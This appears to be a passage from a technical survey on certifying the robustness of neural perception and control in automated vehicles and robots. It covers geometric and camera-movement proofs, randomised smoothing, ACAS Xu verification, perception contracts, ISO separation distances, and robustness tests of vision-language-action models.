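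Dividing the range into smaller pieces also helps. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) bounds each pixel with several line segments instead of one. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method certified 91% of digits when the 60-degree range was divided into 6-degree pieces. Its own method, which uses single lines, certified 86% with the same pieces, but 98% with 1-degree pieces, at 0.40 seconds per image. The original method needed 211 seconds for the same result, partly because the older program can't use a graphics processor.

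### Moving the camera

Rotating a picture is different from turning the object in it. If a parked car turns by 3 degrees, the camera may see parts of it that were hidden before, and no calculation on the old pixels can supply them. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, get closer to a physical change by moving the camera in three dimensions. For a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a road marking, geometry determines where each point in the image goes. The matrix that gives its new position is

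$$H = K\left(R - \frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K^{-1}$$

where $K$ describes the lens, $R$ is the camera's rotation, $t$ is its movement, and $n$ and $d$ are the direction and distance of the surface. Because $t$ is divided by $d$, moving the camera by 10 cm changes the image of a sign 5 m away about ten times as much as that of a sign 50 m away.

The results are much weaker than those for rotated digits.

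| What the network judges | Change covered by the proof | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Camera turns sideways by up to 1° | 76% |
| Handwritten digits | Camera turns sideways by up to 5° | 25% |
| Whether a runway is visible | Camera moves by up to 10 cm | 16% |
| Whether a runway is visible | Camera turns by up to 1° | 1% |
| Type of traffic sign | Camera turns by up to 5° or moves by up to 1 m | 0% |

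The runway network was not trained for robustness, so such training might raise its figures. For the traffic signs, 178 checks ran out of time, so the zero partly reflects the verifier's limits. The method also assumes that nothing comes between the camera and the surface as the view changes, which excludes cases like the parked ambulance that hid a stop sign.

Researchers have verified camera movements in scenes that are not flat, but only over tiny distances. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a set of indoor scenes in which the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre either way. Covering 10 cm with ranges of that size would take 5,000 separate proofs.

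### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of a scene, moves an object at random in each, runs the network on all of them and uses the most common answer. It needs no access to the network's internals.

Suppose the displacements of a parked car follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network answers "go" with probability $p$. If the real car moves by a distance $\delta$, the centre of the distribution moves with it. The old and new distributions overlap, so the probability of "go" cannot fall below

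$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. "Go" is certain to remain the most common answer while this is above one half, which gives the certified radius:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma$ = 0.25 m and $p$ = 99%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58 m. The true value of $p$ is unknown, but if 300 random copies all give "go", $p$ is at least 99% with 95% confidence. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to 0.77 m, even if they all gave "go".

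The method can also combine different kinds of movement. With noise of 0.25 m in position and 5 degrees in heading, the certificate covers every shift $x$ (in metres) and turn $\theta$ (in degrees) for which

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{x}{0.25}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\theta}{5}\right)^2} \le 2.33$$

A shift of 30 cm together with a turn of 8 degrees gives 2.0, so the certificate covers it. The chosen noise levels determine how many centimetres of shift count the same as one degree of turn.

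The guarantee applies only to the most common answer among the copies, so the vehicle has to use that answer when driving. At ten decisions a second, judging 300 copies for each decision takes 3,000 runs of the network every second. More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$ but also makes the copies harder to judge. *TSS* (2020) obtained the first useful certificates of this kind on a large set of ordinary photographs, but it reports a loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

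The most demanding assumption is that the software can generate the displaced scenes faithfully. With an object list, it only has to change a few numbers, but with a camera image it has to fill in the road behind the car. If the real car moves by 30 cm, the software starts from a different image, yet it must still produce the same scenes for the same final positions. A smear where the car used to stand would break this condition, and the formula would no longer hold. Durand and colleagues point out that earlier work on smoothing over camera movements needed a three-dimensional point cloud of the scene. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complex changes, but these are still changes to the image rather than to the physical scene.

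Software that works with positions avoids this problem. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) smooths a model that predicts where pedestrians will walk. In one scenario, deliberately disturbing the observed positions moved the unsmoothed model's prediction by more than 2 m, while the smoothed model's prediction stayed within its certified bound.

### Collision avoidance in aircraft

The best-known proofs about a safety system concern ACAS Xu, which issues turning instructions to keep an aircraft from colliding with another. Its prototype uses 45 neural networks with 300 neurons each. Their five inputs describe the relative position and heading of the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Each network scores five possible instructions, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

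In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One property is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The proof must cover every combination of the five inputs that fits this description.

This is difficult because each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 300 neurons have up to $2^{300}$ combinations of states, about $10^{90}$. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that treating every neuron as two separate cases quickly becomes impossible. The algorithm therefore splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to. This allowed Katz and colleagues to verify networks ten times larger than earlier methods could handle.

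*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original proofs took from seconds to days and some never finished. Checking four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each makes 186 tasks. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each task.

These proofs cover a whole region of physical situations, whereas an image certificate covers only images close to one recorded image. They also specify the correct answer, so a network that is consistently wrong fails. A similar property for a car might be that the planner must brake whenever a stopped vehicle is less than 40 m ahead. But a planner that receives five numbers for each of 30 objects has 150 inputs. Splitting the range of every input in half gives 32 pieces for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and about $10^{45}$ for the planner.

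### Taxiing by camera

A network trained to generate images can reduce the thousands of inputs in an image to a few. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. Its developers joined it to an image generator, and the combined network has 203,000 parameters and four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier must prove that the steering command stays within a stated distance of a simple linear formula, and it has about 15 minutes on average for each of 60 tasks.

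The competition includes a similar task for cars. The generator draws a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that when the true distance varies within a small range, the estimate stays within a slightly larger one. Such a proof comes close to showing that a camera-based judgement holds when a real object moves slightly. However, it covers only images the generator can produce, and a real street may contain things the generator never draws.

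### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits how wrong perception may be, and engineers then prove that the vehicle remains safe under every error within that limit. The detector's output does not have to stay the same. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives two requirements. The contract must include every output the real perception software can produce in the conditions the contract covers, and the controller must keep the vehicle within a safe set of states whichever of the allowed outputs perception returns.

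Suppose a vehicle 2.11 m wide drives in a lane 3.5 m wide, so it can be up to 69.5 cm off centre without leaving the lane. At each step, the controller corrects half of the measured offset, and wind or an uneven road can push the vehicle sideways by up to 20 cm. If the measurement is wrong by at most $e$ and the present offset is at most $r$, the next offset is at most

$$\frac{r}{2} + \frac{e}{2} + 0.20\ \text{m}$$

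With $r$ = 0.695 m, the vehicle stays in the lane if the error $e$ is at most 29.5 cm. The proof holds whether the error comes from a shadow, a moved cone or a worn lane marking.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes the choice of contract as a compromise. A contract that allows only the network's exact outputs is as hard to analyse as the network, while one that allows any output is easy to understand but useless for proving safety. The paper therefore starts from a proof that assumes perfect perception and works out which perception errors leave the proof valid.

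Researchers have used contracts to prove that a camera-guided car stays in its lane, and *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies them to automatic landing. The contracts come from recorded data, so real perception may not always stay within the limit. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) addresses this problem for automatic emergency braking, using perception models that are highly likely, but not certain, to include the real errors.

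An object that perception misses needs a different kind of limit, because it has no measured position. A contract could state that perception never misses a pedestrian for more than five frames in a row. At 10 m/s and ten frames a second, this adds 5 m to the earlier stopping distance of 22.5 m. But in the simulation with the parked ambulance, detection of the stop sign stayed unreliable for about nine frames. If a van can make perception miss a pedestrian for that long, the contract is false and can't support a proof of safety.

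### The largest certified systems

In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winning automatic proof tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, since some of that network's tasks change only a single pixel.

Proofs for geometric changes have been done at a smaller scale. Cohen and colleagues certified 18% of the images they tested on a network with 3.6 million parameters, for rotations of up to 5 degrees, at 3.7 seconds per image. They verified classifiers and name object detection as their next step. The competition includes a much reduced detector that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, and the proof succeeds if at least one box still identifies the same object. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026)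 extends such methods from labels to the actions of camera-guided robots. None of these results covers a complete driving system with several cameras, a tracker and a planner.

The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the 2026 competition returned at least one incorrect verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed tool did so 94 times and the winner once. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the real network rounds its numbers, which can change the answer very close to a boundary.

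### Certificates for wrong answers

A proof that the answer stays the same does not show that the answer is right. Suppose a vehicle 2.11 m wide is passing slowly between two bollards 2.31 m apart. It fits if its path is no more than 10 cm off centre. Even when the real path is exactly central, smoothing with 0.25 m of sideways noise moves the bollards too far for the vehicle to fit in 69% of the copies. The most common answer is therefore "stop", with a certified radius of 12 cm, although the vehicle could drive through.

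Near a real safety boundary, a large certified radius can be evidence of a fault, as it was for the handwritten-digit classifier. Suppose a parked car leaves 10 cm more clearance than the planner needs. If a certificate proves that the planner's speed and path stay the same when the car moves up to 58 cm in any direction, then the planner fails to react when the car comes too close.

The stated range therefore has to depend on the street. For this car, an engineer could require "go" for every shift of up to 5 cm towards the lane, and "slow down or move over" for every shift of 10 cm or more. The decision can then flip anywhere in the 5 cm between the two ranges, provided that slowing down is also safe there. Bound propagation can handle such lopsided ranges, whereas a single smoothing radius is the same in every direction. Proving both requirements would cover both demands of stability for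 this one movement.

### Adding and removing objects

A certificate for moving a parked car by 58 cm does not cover removing it or putting a cone beside it. Covering removal takes a finite number of further proofs, one for each object or group of objects that might be missing. A new object can appear anywhere, so each proof has to cover an area of possible positions. If each covers one square metre, a 60 by 20 m area needs 1,200 proofs for one object of one type and heading.

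*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) certifies a network's answers against a patch that covers part of an image with any content. The usual method shows the network many narrow strips of the image, one at a time, and counts each answer as a vote. In an image 224 pixels wide, with one strip starting at each pixel column, a patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 50 strips that are 19 pixels wide. The patch can therefore move at most 50 votes from the leading answer to another, which narrows the lead by 100, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe.

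With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 64 cm wide at a distance of 20 m spans 32 pixels, which is enough for a cone but not for a parked van. The certificate also requires the answer to stay the same whatever the patch shows. That is appropriate for a sticker on a stop sign, but not for a child stepping into the road, because the planner has to react to the child.

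## Robots that handle objects or work beside people

A robot arm in a factory uses a distance formula to decide when a person is too close, much as an automated vehicle does with the car in front. A robot that learned its movements from demonstrations can rely on the wrong features of a scene, as a learned planner can. But a stopped arm has no traffic behind it, so a false alarm usually delays work without reducing safety. A robot also has to touch things, so it must judge what to pick up and where to put it down as well as what to avoid.

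### How close a person may come

In speed and separation monitoring, a robot may keep moving near people as long as it can stop before it touches anyone. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set out the smallest permissible distance in 2016. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for installing industrial robots, moved the formulas into a binding annex. The protective separation distance is

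$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The table uses the definitions in *Safe physical HRI* (2019). The values are for an arm that moves towards a person at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 5 m/s², so it stops after 0.3 s.

| Term | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 m |
| $S_r$ | Distance the robot covers before it brakes | 0.10 m |
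| $S_s$ | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.10 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty in the robot's own position | almost 0 |

The total is 0.83 m. The person's speed of 1.6 m/s is the value used when the system does not measure that speed, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). For a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s, *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives a similar distance of about 0.8 m.

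Suppose a person stands 0.85 m from a robot arm. The arm keeps moving, but it stops if the next distance reading is 3 cm shorter. The person may have swayed forward, or the sensor may have made an error. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* lists a scanner's coarse resolution and errors in combining its scans among the causes of uncertainty in such readings.

An error in the reaction time is more dangerous because it doesn't cause a stop that would reveal it. If the software takes 10 ms longer than the calculation allows, the person and the arm come 2.6 cm closer together than planned. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* therefore requires the distance terms to include the software's worst-case running time.

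### Measuring the person's speed

If the system assumes that a person always moves at 1.6 m/s, errors in measuring their speed can't change the judgement, but the arm stops for everyone within 0.83 m, even someone standing still. If the system measures the speed instead, the required distance is 0.35 m for a motionless person and increases by 0.30 m for each additional metre per second. The arm can then run while a person stands still 0.50 m away, but it stops if they lean towards it at slightly more than 0.5 m/s. A measurement error of the same size would also stop it.

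The shorter distance also depends on the person not speeding up. Someone who stands still 0.36 m from the arm and suddenly steps forward at 1.6 m/s can touch it before it stops.

A gradual response avoids most of the unnecessary stops. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) turns the formula round to give the highest speed at which the robot may approach a person at distance $S$:

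$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT)^2 + 2a(S-c)} - aT - v_h$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $a$ the robot's braking deceleration, $T$ its reaction time, and $c$ the sum of the last three terms in the table. When the person is 0.82 m away, the arm in the example only slows from 1 m/s to 0.98 m/s. It doesn't have to stop until the person is 0.31 m away. The factory cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a simpler version, in which the speed falls linearly between an outer warning field and an inner protective field.

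Faster sensors and brakes also shorten the distance, but the published figures need checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates 0.236 m, before adding $C$ and $Z_d$, for an arm that moves at up to 5 m/s, reacts in 4 ms and stops in 100 ms. The calculation allows only 5 cm for braking, but steady braking from 5 m/s in 100 ms takes 25 cm, which would raise the total to about 0.44 m.

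### What the factory rules leave out

The basic formula treats everyone as if they were walking straight at the robot. It doesn't need an object's class, predicted path or track history, so the sequence of errors in Tempe could not occur. A trolley left in the protective field stops the arm just as a person would. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* points out that other robots and driverless transport vehicles also enter these areas. A system that lets these machines come closer than people has to distinguish between the two, which makes it dangerous again to label a person as a machine.

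Reachable sets, used to find collision-relevant vehicles, also work for robots. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), a robot can keep working while a person is about 0.2 m away if it uses methods that calculate everywhere the robot and the person could be. These methods need continuous measurements of the person's posture, so a brief loss of tracking matters more than it does with a light curtain, which stops the robot whenever someone crosses it.

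Power and force limiting permits contact, so it has no counterpart in driving. According to *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025), the robot may touch a person if the energy it transfers stays below a limit for that part of the body. The standard lists limits for 29 body regions. If a person bends down and their face is now where their arm was, a permitted speed can become too high even though the person is no closer. Stopping is not always safe either, since a robot arm that has pinned a hand against a table may keep pressing after it stops.

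### Moved objects and remembered movements

None of these rules covers whether the robot picks up the right object. Robots increasingly choose objects using vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, and many models succeed more than 90% of the time.

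*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scores mostly measure memory, because the objects in the test scenes stand almost exactly where they stood in training. When objects swapped places, the success rates of the models OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero in all four groups of tasks. A newer model, π0.5, scored between 8% and 38%. After the researchers removed the salad dressing, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they put a tin of soup there, it picked up the soup.

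This is another case of causal confusion. LIBERO provides 50 demonstrations of each task in nearly the same layout, so a network can fit them equally well by locating the bottle or by memorizing its position.

Swapping objects is a large change. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) tested smaller ones in *RageVLA* by moving the object to be picked up in steps of 7 cm. They compared π0.5 with their own model, RageVLA, in 200 simulated attempts at each distance in each of two directions across the table.

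| Object moved by | π0.5, first direction | π0.5, second direction | RageVLA, first direction | RageVLA, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 92% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 61% | 88% | 94% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 18.5% | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 7% | 86.5% | 49.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% | 44.5% | 26% |

By interpolation, π0.5 fails half the time once the object has moved about 16 or 17 cm. At 7 cm it fails in fewer than one attempt in ten, so "collapse" overstates the effect of a slight shift, at least for this model. The table doesn't cover shifts of one or two centimetres. The last row understates both models' performance because half of those attempts were impossible, for example when the object was out of the arm's reach. RageVLA succeeded in 83% and 52% of the possible attempts, and π0.5 succeeded in none.

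### Teaching a robot to look

RageVLA's training data supply the scenes that the original demonstrations lack. A program moves and turns the objects at random, then moves the demonstrated path of the gripper along with the object it is handling:

$$\tilde{T}_e = \tilde{T}_o\,T_o^{-1}\,T_e$$

where $T_o$ and $T_e$ are the original position and orientation of the object and the gripper, and the tilde marks the new ones. The gripper therefore approaches the object in the same way wherever it stands. A simulator replays each new movement and keeps it only if the task succeeds, which produced more than 130,000 training examples.

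The model also receives a list of detected objects and their positions. When Singh and Kanjilal assigned each object another object's position in this list but left the camera images unchanged, the success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. This is good evidence that the robot acts on the positions it receives instead of repeating a remembered movement, so an error in the list can misdirect the arm. The typical position error in simulation is below 3 mm, but the detector learned from exact labels that are not available in a real kitchen.

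The developers tested their own model and trained it only once. They changed the training data and the inputs together, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped, or whether π0.5 would do as well with the same data. They name testing on a physical robot as a next step.

### Adding objects, and moving the robot itself

Moving the target is harder for most models than surrounding it with clutter. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the two changes separately on ten models. For five of them, adding unfamiliar objects lowered the success rate only slightly, while moving or turning the target lowered it considerably. Ignoring clutter meets the first demand of stability, but a robot can do this without recognising anything if it always reaches for the same place.

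Changing the robot's own starting position lowered success rates more than changing the objects did. Fei and colleagues changed the arm's starting joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5 (presumably radians, or about 6 to 29 degrees). The success rate of π0 fell from 94.2% to 6.6%, and that of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 37.2%. Changing the objects lowered the rates only to 70.4% and 77.1%. PlanT 2.0 showed a similar weakness when researchers turned the vehicle instead of moving an obstacle.

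Newer models do better on the same kinds of change. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports scores of 82.1% with altered objects and 66.0% with an altered starting position for a model that outputs movements relative to what it sees instead of in fixed room coordinates. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another model scores 96.75% on the standard tasks and 80.03% on the 10,030 altered versions. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still finds that its model has trouble adapting its movements to objects in unfamiliar places.

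These averages don't measure the failure rate in an ordinary kitchen. Fei and colleagues removed altered scenes that all or most models could solve, so the remaining set is harder than a random sample. *RoboSeed* ran each altered scene once, so some of its failures may be chance variation. All the success rates in this part of the section come from simulations.

### A failed task and an unsafe one

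LIBERO counts an attempt as successful if the objects reach the required arrangement within the time limit. A robot can still pass if it knocks over a glass on the way to the basket. If the bottle is missing, a robot that detects this and waits scores zero, as does one that picks up the wrong item. The success rates therefore don't measure how often robots cause accidents.

Grasping at empty air is usually harmless, but it becomes a safety failure if someone's hand is now where the bottle used to be. A separation monitor could then stop the arm regardless of the learned model's output, but it would not prevent a robot from fetching cleaning fluid instead of water. Hartmann and colleagues also note that the 2025 standard excludes domestic applications, where many of these judgements would arise.

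### When the danger depends on meaning

A robot about to put a cup down beside a laptop should choose another place if the cup is full and open. If the cup is empty, the same movement is harmless, although the distances between the objects are unchanged. The colour of the cup makes no difference. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such common-sense constraints semantic safety. Its examples include not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

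A group at Google DeepMind built a collection of test questions called ASIMOV. Some of the questions differ in a single decisive detail. One example pairs a question about placing paper under the object shown with a question about placing a finger there. In another, a caretaker has just mopped a school corridor and either puts up warning signs or leaves without them. Context can also decide the answer. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be right for a demolition robot but is wrong for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

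For a larger set, software added hazards to ordinary photographs, such as a small child beside a robot that is crushing rubbish. The original and edited photographs would make a natural pair if a tester asked the same question about both. Many automatically written instructions are less useful because a model can judge them without looking at the picture. For example, swinging a chainsaw around is wrong whatever the picture shows. Sermanet and colleagues collected a further set by hand partly to deal with this weakness.

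The models also consulted a "constitution", a list of written safety rules, before answering. The best result was 84.3% agreement with the reference answers. Software that revised the rules after finding difficult cases raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. Such revisions matter because a simple rule against liquids near electrical devices would also forbid a sealed bottle.

### Two errors behind one score

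An agreement rate of 84.3% does not show how a model reacts to a changed detail. Suppose a model has that accuracy on a set of paired scenes. Let $x$ be the share of pairs in which it gets exactly one scene right, and $y$ the share in which it gets both wrong. The average error per scene is then

$$\frac{x + 2y}{2} = 0.157, \qquad x = 0.314 - 2y$$

If the changed detail is irrelevant, such as the cup's colour, both scenes have the same right answer, so a model that gets exactly one right has changed its verdict for no reason. A model that gets exactly one right when the detail is decisive, such as whether the cup is full, has kept its verdict when it should have changed it. In either case $x$ can be anywhere from 0 to 31.4%. A tester has to report $x$ separately for irrelevant and decisive details.

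Tests of robot instructions come close to measuring both errors, but they measure task success rather than safety judgements. Fei and colleagues tested ten models and found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning lowered the success rate by 25.3 points on average. When they changed the meaning by naming a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robots usually still fetched the original object. OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction at all, so its relatively small drop under rewording (15.6 points) is partly due to ignoring the words.

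A flaw in the test may explain part of the corresponding result in LIBERO-PRO. Singh and Kanjilal found that the usual test software still gives the robot the old instruction after the goal has changed. They cite an independent rerun, posted in an online discussion and not peer-reviewed, in which π0.5 succeeded in 4% of the changed tasks with the old instruction and 26% with the correct one. In a paired test, researchers have to confirm that the decisive detail reached the model before they count an unchanged answer as an error.
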